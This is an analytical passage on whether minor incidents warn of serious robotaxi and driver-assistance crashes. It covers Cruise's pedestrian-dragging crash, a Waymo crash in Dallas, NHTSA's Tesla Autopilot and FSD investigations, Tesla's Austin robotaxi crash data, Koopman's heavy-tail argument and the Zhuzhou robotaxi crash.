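NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) asked Cruise for the data needed to look for a wider pattern: every pedestrian conflict since June 2021, month by month, along with the miles driven. It defined conflicts to include contacts, evasive maneuvers and near misses that either party perceived. It asked separately about cases in which a car lost track of someone around the time of a collision and then responded badly.

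Cruise identified 2,759 reports, 1,113 of which involved a conflict with a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the inquiry. Five of those conflicts were collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car took some action to avoid the pedestrian.

This is a small accident pyramid, with about 220 conflicts for each collision. But the closing document gives no monthly rates and no figure for human drivers, so the 1,113 conflicts could reflect reckless driving by the fleet or just a busy city and a sensitive definition of a conflict. A narrower count by Cruise of conflicts in which its cars sped up toward someone in a crosswalk would have been more useful.

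NHTSA never determined whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough. It closed the inquiry in January 2025 because Cruise had shut down its operations and already filed a recall. The recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision, so it would have prevented the dragging but not the impact at 18.6 mph.

### Moving after a collision

The pullover was a normal function of the car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the dragging, filed in November, says that after a collision the car would pull over out of traffic "in many cases". The software responsible for this had to choose a response after every collision it detected, including minor ones, so Cruise had been using it on the road for two years.

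Earlier pullovers would have given little warning, because they usually worked as Cruise intended, such as by moving a car out of the way after another driver bumped it from behind. Even if the software had misidentified which side of the car was hit, the pullover would have done no harm unless someone was under the car. Neither the recall filing nor NHTSA's closing document describes an earlier pullover caused by this mistake.

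Cruise could have looked for the mistake by checking the video of each minor contact against the point of impact that the software recorded. A wrong point of impact after a harmless scrape would have been a precursor of the dragging, even if the car had then stayed still. Cruise could also have found the danger without a precursor, by asking what the car would do with a person under it. In its letter, NHTSA asked whether Cruise's design requirements and tests had covered that situation before the crash.

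Cruise may have had a more direct warning from inside the company. A former employee told Mathews that the cars couldn't detect objects too close to the ground, and that staff joked that a Cruise might run over the mayor's cat. This resembles the fault described in Cruise's recall, which could occur after a car hit a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". But the employee spoke anonymously and after the crash, and the published account doesn't specify whether the two problems involved the same sensors or software.

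The same person thought Cruise's internal database held too many "unwanted public interactions", a seemingly broad category that included cars freezing at four-way stops. Managers might have slowed down in response to a rising total, but they wouldn't have known from it to check the collision software. Another former employee said that Cruise tested the cars thoroughly before launch, and that in 2022 it shrank or stopped the fleet over even small issues.

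Cruise's two earlier recalls also gave little warning of the October dragging. Both involved wrong predictions about vehicles. The bus crash is the most similar, since the software was also wrong about something it couldn't see, but its error was in predicting how the bus's two joined sections would move. Fixing that error wouldn't have helped Cruise locate a pedestrian after an impact. The hard-braking collisions involved almost the opposite problem from the October impact, in which the car braked too late.

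Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of traffic so readily. He has no direct evidence, but Uber had made a similar trade-off when it suppressed hard braking to avoid false stops. If he is right, Cruise's cars could have blocked fewer streets while posing a higher risk of dragging someone.

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations. It concluded that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in Cruise's first 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%. At the upper end of that range, the crash was unlucky but not astonishing. The actual rate could also be higher than Cruise thought, since one event in 5 million miles is compatible with anything from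 one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

Even by Cruise's estimate, the fault would matter in a large fleet. At Waymo's current pace of more than 4 million miles a week, such a collision would happen every two and a half weeks to six months. But by Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco have a serious crash about every 2.5 million miles, so a fleet with this fault could still be safer overall than human drivers.

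A good average is therefore a poor reason to keep running cars with a known fault. When safety staff and engineers asked on October 3 whether to ground the fleet, Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said the data didn't justify it, according to Mathews. Cruise had fixed the bus fault in two days, but it ran driverless cars with the pullover fault until October 26, two days after the DMV suspended its California permit.

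### What reached the records

Cruise's incident team first logged the collision as minor and raised it to the highest level about two hours after the crash. Remote staff had seen or heard part of what happened, and one later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". But the law firm found no sign that Cruise had spoken to them until an internal review more than a week later.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, on October 3 and October 11. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's findings, nobody had told the paralegal who filed the second report to include it. NHTSA received the full video on October 3, but a researcher who relied on the written reports that month would have learned about the impact and not the fault that later led to Cruise's recall.

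Even the number of injured pedestrians is uncertain. The law firm repeated a company statement that the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in over 5 million miles, although Cruise had already reported the August contact to NHTSA as an injury. Cruise may not have counted knee pain as an injury in that statement. More than 200 employees joined the response to the October crash at some point, yet the first records of it were wrong. Records of minor collisions that nobody investigated closely are unlikely to be more accurate.

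### A similar crash in Dallas

In August 2026, an SUV hit a man crossing a Dallas street outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. He later died. Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026) gives further details from Waymo and the police.

| | Cruise, San Francisco | Waymo, Dallas |
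|---|---|---|
| Speed of the vehicle that first hit the pedestrian | 21.7 mph | About 35 mph |
| Robotaxi's response to the pedestrian in the road | Sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph as she crossed its lane | Slowed from about 24 to 5 mph in case he entered its lane |
| Contact with the robotaxi | Front bumper, at 18.6 mph | Left rear side, at about 5 mph |
| Robotaxi's behavior afterwards | Stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet | Stopped |
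| Outcome | Severe injuries | Death |

Cruise staff had called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through a collision like the one in San Francisco. The Waymo didn't have to do this, because it detected the man about 150 feet away and slowed down in case he walked into its lane. Slowing down also helped when the SUV threw him into the lane instead. Ordinary caution can therefore reduce the harm from a collision that the software doesn't predict.

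The Waymo's decision was easier, though, because the man was moving toward its lane, whereas the woman in San Francisco had already left the Cruise's lane when the Nissan hit her. The Dallas crash is also weak evidence of how Waymo's software would respond to a person trapped under the front of the car, because the man hit the side near the back. Stopping was the safer choice wherever the software concluded he had hit the car.

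Neither crash shows how often such crashes happen, and nobody has shown that Waymo's record of minor collisions predicted its better response. Ranking the two crashes by severity of injury would also be misleading for judging the software. The Dallas crash would rank as worse because it counts as a death, but the SUV probably did most of the harm. In San Francisco, the Cruise ran over the woman, who was injured, and then made her injuries worse by driving on.

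## Tesla's driver-assistance and robotaxi crashes

The Cruise and the Waymo in those two crashes had nobody at the wheel. A Tesla on Autopilot has a driver who is supposed to correct the software's mistakes, so most Autopilot crashes involve failures by both the software and the driver. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets, but the driver must supervise it just as closely.

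Teslas using driver assistance have had many severe crashes but have almost no public record of minor ones, whereas Waymo has had many minor crashes and three serious ones. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments that the company reported for the first nine months of 2026.

### The Autopilot investigation

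NHTSA opened its main investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas ran into vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. By June 2022 it had identified 16 crashes, including collisions with road-maintenance trucks, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). These crashes injured at least 15 people and killed one.

All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact, enough time to travel more than 750 feet at 65 mph. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

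Autopilot monitored attention by checking for hands on the steering wheel. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, and nine had received no warning until the last minute. A company could count attention warnings as small events, but the count would have identified few of these drivers.

The investigation grew to cover 956 reported crashes. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA set aside about half because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. The counts come from its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which gives injuries by group only for crashes through August 2022.

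| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Injuries through August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tesla's front hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | 49 in 143 crashes |
| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 | 3 in 53 crashes |
| The driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 | 0 | 1 in 55 crashes |

Frontal crashes made up 45% of the total but included all 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. If the other 256 crashes had been fatal at the same rate, about 16 of them would have been fatal. If Tesla had prevented half of those 256 crashes, the total would have fallen by 27%, but the number of deaths would have been the same.

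Most drivers in the frontal crashes had time to react. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds, and in only 8 was it visible for less than 2. In 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could determine how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

NHTSA blamed the crashes on a mismatch between how capable Autopilot seemed and how weakly it checked that drivers were paying attention. The agency compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then turned off its steering. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed, which encourages drivers to stay involved.

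In most of the frontal crashes, the driver wasn't watching the road, which is reason enough to address inattention. But this analysis can't show how many Autopilot drivers are inattentive, because a sample of crashes leaves out drivers who looked up and braked in time. It also can't show whether the same people would have paid more attention without Autopilot.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and updated their software to make the warnings more effective. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the update worked. The number of warnings can't show whether it did, because a rise could mean either stricter checks or less attentive drivers.

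### Crossing trailers

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove under another crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, again killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB investigated both crashes and found that in each, neither the car nor its driver took evasive action. It faulted the truck drivers for failing to yield and the Tesla drivers for relying too much on Autopilot, whose design let them stop paying attention.

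In Tesla's case, the precursor was itself a fatal crash. After that first death, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to monitor drivers' attention. Three years later, drivers could still use Autopilot on highways with cross traffic, which it wasn't designed to handle. In another fatal crash, in July 2023, a Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

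Autopilot's hardware and software changed a great deal between 2016 and 2023, so a single programming fault probably didn't cause all three crashes. They happened because Tesla let people use the system on roads with cross traffic and the drivers stopped watching. Investigators had identified that cause by 2017 without counting any minor collisions.

Minor collisions might not have revealed this danger anyway. A car's hood can pass beneath a trailer, so the windshield and roof take the impact, and at highway speed such a crash is rarely mild. When the outcome is mild, it is usually because the driver noticed the truck and braked.

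### Why the minor events are missing

When a driver brakes for a truck that Autopilot has missed, nobody has to report it, so there is no public record. Even California's old disengagement reports didn't cover privately owned cars. Yet these interventions may be the most informative small events that driver assistance produces.

Light collisions are also missing, because the federal thresholds exclude driver-assistance crashes that cause only property damage unless an airbag fires, and Tesla often wouldn't know about them. According to NHTSA, Tesla mostly receives crash data from its cars when an airbag or a similar explosive safety device fires. Airbags fire in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. If Tesla's crashes have a similar mix, its automatic data would miss four or five police-reportable crashes for each one they capture. The data can also miss very severe crashes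 if the impact destroys the car's antenna or the car has no cellular connection.

In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) examined 2,380 federal reports from 2021 to 2024. They found that airbags had deployed in most of the crashes, even though the data included robotaxis.

Outsiders also can't sort the severe crashes by cause. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far. Tesla withholds the crash description in 99.9% of them, along with the software version and whether the car was on a road where Tesla meant the system to work. Lambert has been identifying fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city and time, to local news stories. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported the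 latest additions in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

A report that driver assistance was on doesn't show that the system caused the crash. In June 2026, a Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). Federal investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). Someone with only the coded report would probably have attributed this death to the software.

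### Fewer takeovers and less attention

Even a complete record of takeovers could be misleading, because people monitor software less reliably when it rarely fails, as the Uber case showed. The rate of crashes caused by software errors is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the driver fails to correct. The figures below are invented.

| Per million miles | Old software | New software, equally attentive drivers | New software, less attentive drivers |
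|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous software errors | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share that drivers miss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 999 | 99.9 | 98 |
| Crashes | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |

The new software makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, and takeovers fall by about 90% in both of the last two columns. Crashes also fall by 90% with attentive drivers, but they double with less attentive ones. The takeover rate is little help in telling these outcomes apart, because drivers still catch nearly all the errors in both.

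Crashes can also become more severe, because a driver who is looking at a phone doesn't brake at all. A driver who sees a hazard late can still reduce the impact speed by about 16 mph by braking firmly for one second.

It isn't clear how large this effect is in Teslas. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design "invited greater driver confidence", which supports the first step of the argument. To test the rest, Tesla would have to measure how often drivers miss errors and how that changes as the software improves. Without that measurement, a falling takeover rate is good evidence that the software makes fewer mistakes but weak evidence that people are safer using it.

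### Full Self-Driving in glare, in fog and at red lights

FSD relies on cameras alone. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether it detects when glare, fog or dust has impaired its view and warns the driver in time. By March 2026, the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD hadn't detected the poor visibility, had warned the driver only just before impact, or both. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, and this one covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

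As with the trailers, the remedy came after a death. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and started developing an update to its visibility checks the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

At least six of the nine crashes have no reported injury, so they are the kind of less harmful crash that could help predict serious ones. Tesla might not have to report a similar crash under the current thresholds. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had kept it from consistently identifying such crashes, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting.

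The inquiry was still open in July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let the agency calculate crash rates that nobody outside the company can now calculate. It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into traffic violations. At that time it had 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody, according to its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered an intersection against a red light, and four of those six injured someone. In other reports, FSD moved into oncoming lanes.

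These violations are more likely than most minor collisions to be precursors of serious crashes. A Tesla that runs a red light at an empty intersection has made the same mistake as one that runs a red light and hits a crossing car, and the outcomes differ only because of the timing of other traffic. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault seemed repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but that may not fix the cause elsewhere.

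NHTSA knows about most of the harmless violations only because drivers complained. Of the 58 reports, 44 were complaints, and 3 of those involved a crash. The total had reached 80 by December 2025, according to EVMagz. Tesla probably has records of many more. In January 2026, it still had 8,313 keyword matches to check by hand, many of them unrelated to violations, according to its request for more time (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA later extended Tesla's deadline for some of the data to April 13 (NHTSA, 2026).

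Other small events have led to nothing worse. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It also closed an inquiry into Smart Summon, which moves a car through a parking lot while the owner stands outside. The Crash Report, an anonymous website, reports 97 crashes and no injuries in that inquiry. If that is right, Smart Summon has had many minor crashes and no serious ones, presumably because it works only at low speed.

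### Tesla's statistics and its critics

Tesla says its systems are much safer than ordinary driving. It reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026). Its chief financial officer has reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person.

Senators Markey and Blumenthal disputed such claims in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), which was based largely on a Reuters investigation. They objected that Tesla had compared airbag crashes in its own cars with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. They also objected that Tesla had compared fairly new Teslas with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features, and that it counted a crash against FSD only if the system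 was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA uses a 30-second window.

In NHTSA's Autopilot analysis, 43 of the 55 accidental-override crashes through August 2022 came less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering, so the five-second limit might have left out as many as 12 of them (22%).

The senators' objections are good reasons to doubt the size of Tesla's claimed safety advantage, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than human driving. Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse, because airbag crashes have grown faster than miles driven. However, the federal crash counts include Autopilot as well as FSD, and city driving has grown from 36% to 42% of FSD's miles. Calculating reliable crash rates would require Tesla's mileage by system and road type, only part of which NHTSA has requested.

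### The first 14 robotaxi crashes

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. The robotaxis count as automated driving, so Tesla has to report many of their minor crashes. It reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by the news site Electrek that the fleet had driven roughly 800,000 miles, or about 57,000 miles per crash.

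Gioino pointed out that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, by Tesla's own figures. That would make the robotaxis four times as likely to crash. Their crash rate appears almost nine times as high as the usual estimate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fourfold gap. With 14 crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash. The mileage is also uncertain. Electrek put it at 500,000 by November 2025 and Gioino at 700,000, but an error of that size wouldn't explain the gap either.

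The definition of a crash matters more. Two of the five crashes in December and January happened while a robotaxi was reversing at 1 or 2 mph, and human drivers seldom report such contacts. Tesla's 14 crashes equal 17.5 per million miles, which is 73% below the mostly ride-hail benchmark that Kusano and colleagues used for San Francisco. That comparison is probably too favorable to Tesla, because San Francisco's streets are busier than Austin's, federal rules exempt some of the lightest contacts, and the safety monitors may have prevented some crashes. Still, as with Cruise, the same crashes can look much worse or much better than human driving depending on the benchmark.

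### What the narratives changed

Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of these crashes too, arguing that publication would harm it financially. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions it had filed by then. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reports that other drivers caused most of the crashes, for example in rear-end collisions and sideswipes. Electrek, which had often criticized the secrecy, concluded that the release made Tesla's record look better.

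That pattern is normal for automated vehicles. Across all companies, another vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of same-direction sideswipes (Espeland, 2026, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*). The pattern doesn't invalidate the fourfold comparison, because human drivers also get hit by others. Removing crashes that weren't Tesla's fault, without removing the equivalent crashes from the human total, would unfairly favor Tesla.

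The narratives are most useful for identifying causes. The examples below include crashes that Tesla reported after the May release. The last example is from The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

| Crash | What the coded data suggest | What Tesla's narrative describes |
|---|---|---|
| Houston, May 2026 | The robotaxi hit a pole or tree at 2 mph | A remote operator drove it into a hidden tree stump |
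| Austin, June 2026 | The robotaxi was backing up when it collided with an SUV | The robotaxi had stopped, and the SUV reversed into it |
| Dallas, September 2026 | The robotaxi hit a fixed object, and someone went to hospital | It drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and a rider alleged seeking medical care |

The Houston crash was one of several in which an employee was driving the car remotely. In July 2025, a remote operator took over a robotaxi that wouldn't move forward, drove it up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a remote operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek's earlier list of coded reports includes a July 2025 collision with a fixed object at 8 mph that caused a minor injury. This appears to be the fence collision, so one of the fleet's first injuries probably happened under a remote operator's control, not the software's.

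Motorhead counted five such collisions through September 2026 and found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Crash reports omit remote takeovers that end without a collision, so Electrek's observation that every reported takeover ended in one doesn't show how risky takeovers are. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive the cars remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

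These collisions are evidence of problems with the remote driving and with whatever left the cars stuck. We can infer little from them about how the software handles an intersection at 40 mph. Their value as a warning of serious crashes depends largely on how fast Tesla lets its remote operators drive and how close to pedestrians they can go.

Two other collisions seem to have been caused by a software fault that Tesla failed to fix. In September 2025, a robotaxi in Austin turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. In May 2026, one in Dallas did the same at 5 mph. A year before the Dallas crash, Waymo had recalled its cars over collisions with gates and chains.

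### Driverless Teslas

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. Its driverless cars had 24 reported crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, by Motorhead's count, or about one every 80,000 miles. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Without monthly mileage, it's hard to tell how much of the rise after July came from extra driving.

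Even if none of those crashes caused a serious injury, human drivers would have a 71% chance of also going 2 million miles without a serious-injury crash, at the rate in Waymo's benchmark for Austin.

In September, Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals in its driverless form. Cybercabs had eight reported crashes by mid-November, four in driverless cars and four in cars with controls and a human supervisor (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The driverless cars were going no faster than about 5 mph when they crashed, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, while one of the supervised cars crashed at 53 mph. The low speeds of the four driverless crashes are reassuring about the harm so far, but these crashes provide almost no evidence about what the software would do at 53 mph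 with nobody to take over.

A more worrying allegation involves no collisions. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The agency lists four incidents and hasn't decided whether to grant the petition. If the claim is true, the fault would make any collision with a child more severe, and it wouldn't appear in Tesla's crash reports until a car hit somebody.

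## Whether the worst failures are new kinds or larger versions of small ones

A robotaxi can speed past schools many times before it hits a child, and each of those harmless trips is a warning if somebody records it. Other dangerous faults may first appear in a serious crash. The more of the worst failures that happen without earlier signs, the less useful small events are for predicting them.

On one view, nearly all of the worst failures are ordinary faults that happened at higher speed or with a person in the way. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph, and according to the NTSB the child fell and then walked to the curb. The same encounter on a 40 mph road could have been fatal.

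The other view is that software that learns from data fails worst in situations too rare to appear in its training or testing. On this view, each such failure is new, so smaller failures of the same kind don't precede it. Koopman, who reconstructed the crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, has argued this since 2018.

### Hazards without a malfunction

Both views concern software that works as its makers built it. ISO 21448, a standard that ISO (2022) published for the car industry, covers hazards of this type. (A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip.) In ISO's account, harm develops in four steps, shown here with the example of the raised tail lift:

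1. The system has a "functional insufficiency", which means that its specification or performance falls short. The software ignores objects that overhang the road.
2. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency. A truck has parked with its tail lift raised.
3. The car behaves hazardously by driving at the lift.
4. Harm follows if the circumstances allow it and nobody regains control in time. In this example, the car's speed makes the difference.

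The Cruise dragging incident fits this account. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects.

Small events give warning when the first three steps often happen without serious harm. If one encounter in 50 causes serious harm, an average of 49 harmless ones come first. If one in two does, the average is one, and half the time the first encounter causes serious harm. Driving under a crossing trailer at highway speed is probably closer to the second case.

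A new combination of failures can consist of failures that have each happened before. In one of ISO's examples, a driver-assistance system steers incorrectly while the driver isn't watching and the monitoring camera fails to detect the driver's inattention. Each of these could happen many times before all three happen together.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that the industry's safety standards emphasize known hazards. The objection applies less to ISO 21448, which has a separate clause on evaluating unknown scenarios. But nobody can list the unknown scenarios, and their number matters a great deal.

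### The heavy tail

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined two fleets that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. The first fleet's surprises come in 100 kinds, while the second's come in 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. The second fleet faces a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of rare events that add up to a large risk.

The last two rows of this table extend the example under the assumptions that one surprise in 50 does serious harm and that nobody fixes anything during the billion miles.

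| Over 1 billion miles | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Total surprises | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur at least once | Almost certainly all | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after engineers fix every kind they saw | Very high, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |
| Severe events | 20 | 20 |
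| Severe events with an earlier event of the same kind | About 18 | Almost none |

The second fleet is only 1% better after a billion miles and a thousand repairs. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing ineffective.

A stable ratio of harmless surprises to severe ones is not evidence that the two have the same causes. Both fleets have the same accident pyramid, with 49 harmless surprises for each severe one, but small events gave warning of most severe ones in the first fleet and hardly any in the second.

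A company can tell which fleet its own resembles by checking how often the same kinds of surprise recur. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past surprises whose kind has occurred only once, according to a rule that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised. That share would be close to zero for the first fleet and about 99% for the second.

Most of Waymo's recalls followed repeated events, which suggests that serious failures are more often larger versions of small ones than new kinds. But a company is more likely to notice a fault that recurs, so the recalls may overstate how often small failures precede serious ones.

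Squair (2018) pointed out in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash* that very rare events become visible when a company greatly enlarges its fleet, which makes a heavy tail easier to see. At Waymo's current 4 million miles a week, Koopman's second fleet would encounter about four surprises a week, nearly all of them new.

Some failures that engineers call "edge cases" would produce plenty of warnings, though. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or construction zones. A fleet with that fault would soon have many near misses, because such clothing is common. A fault that appears only in situations that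 are also rare on the road would not produce that warning.

By Koopman's definition, any mistake that doesn't come from an equipment defect is an edge case. Calling a crash an edge case therefore doesn't show that it was unforeseeable, although Cruise's chief executive used the term when he defended keeping the fleet on the road after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### The Zhuzhou crash

On the morning of December 6, 2025, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians near a crosswalk in Zhuzhou, in China's Hunan province, and trapped one underneath. *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* (Ngo, 2025) reported that both went into intensive care. The operator was Hello, a bike-sharing company that had entered the robotaxi business that June, and the car was reportedly a Baidu model. An industry insider quoted in Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears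 of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) thought it might be the first known robotaxi crash in China to cause serious injury.

Hello's robotaxis had driven about 70,000 kilometers (43,500 miles) without an accident by August, according to Zhang in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. That record is too short to rule out a high serious-crash rate. Even a fleet with ten times the serious-crash rate of San Francisco's human drivers would have an 84% chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

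Zhou and Lin report in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that a passenger said her Hello robotaxi hit another vehicle on November 28 and drove on for about 200 meters to her destination. Sun, in *A Cornered Beast*, cites this collision as evidence that the December crash "did not come without warning".

But a collision in the preceding week or so isn't remarkable in itself. Hello had 20 to 30 cars in daily trials. If 25 of them each drove 100 miles a day (an invented figure), they would cover 17,500 miles a week. The chance of at least one collision in any given week would be 26% at the crash rate of Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin, and 94% at Cruise's 2017 rate.

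Driving on afterwards is more unusual and more worrying. If the software didn't detect the impact, the same fault could make a car keep driving with a person underneath. But Hello's customer service told the passenger that a safety operator had intervened, so the operator may have decided to continue.

The cause of the December crash was still unclear when The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration* appeared in 2026. A person familiar with the matter told the magazine that the car couldn't stop in time on a road still wet from cleaning. If so, the cars' braking records probably contained the best warnings, since residents said days of street-sprinkling had left the roads slick. A supplier told Sun that Hello had saved money by fitting too few sensors under its cars. But Hello had bought vehicles from Baidu, so the complaint may not apply to the one that crashed.

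Police commissioned technical tests of the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026). Without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the two collisions had a common cause.

### Which crashes had precursors?

An earlier event can resemble a severe crash in its situation, in the part of the system that failed or in the company's weaknesses.

| Severe crash | Earlier event in the same situation | Earlier failure of the same part | Earlier sign of the same organizational weakness | Could anyone have known? |
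|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Yes, test drivers routinely met jaywalkers | No record of one, but probable | Yes, 18 drivers had broken the phone policy | Yes about the drivers, and perhaps about the software by replaying takeovers |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | No known case of a person under the car | No record of one | Yes, driverless cars had repeatedly obstructed emergency crews | Yes, by asking what the car would do with a person under it |
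| Tesla and crossing trailer, 2019 | Yes, the fatal crash of 2016 | Doubtful, since Tesla had changed the hardware and software | Yes, Tesla still allowed Autopilot on roads with cross traffic | Yes, from the investigation of the first death |
| Hello, Zhuzhou, 2025 | Only loosely, a Baidu robotaxi's contact with a pedestrian in Wuhan in 2024 | Unknown | Possibly, a car that drove on after a collision | Unknown until the cause is |

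Koopman argues that Cruise robotaxis' interference with emergency crews gave "ample warnings" that the company had removed its safety supervisors too early (see the entry on Cruise's organization). A supervisor in the car could have prevented it from dragging the pedestrian.

Signs of organizational weakness are the easiest to find, and earlier failures of the same part are the hardest. One reason is that poor supervision can cause visible problems every day, while a software fault may appear only in unusual conditions. Investigators also search hardest for a software fault after it has hurt somebody, so a lack of earlier records is weak evidence that the fault had not appeared before.

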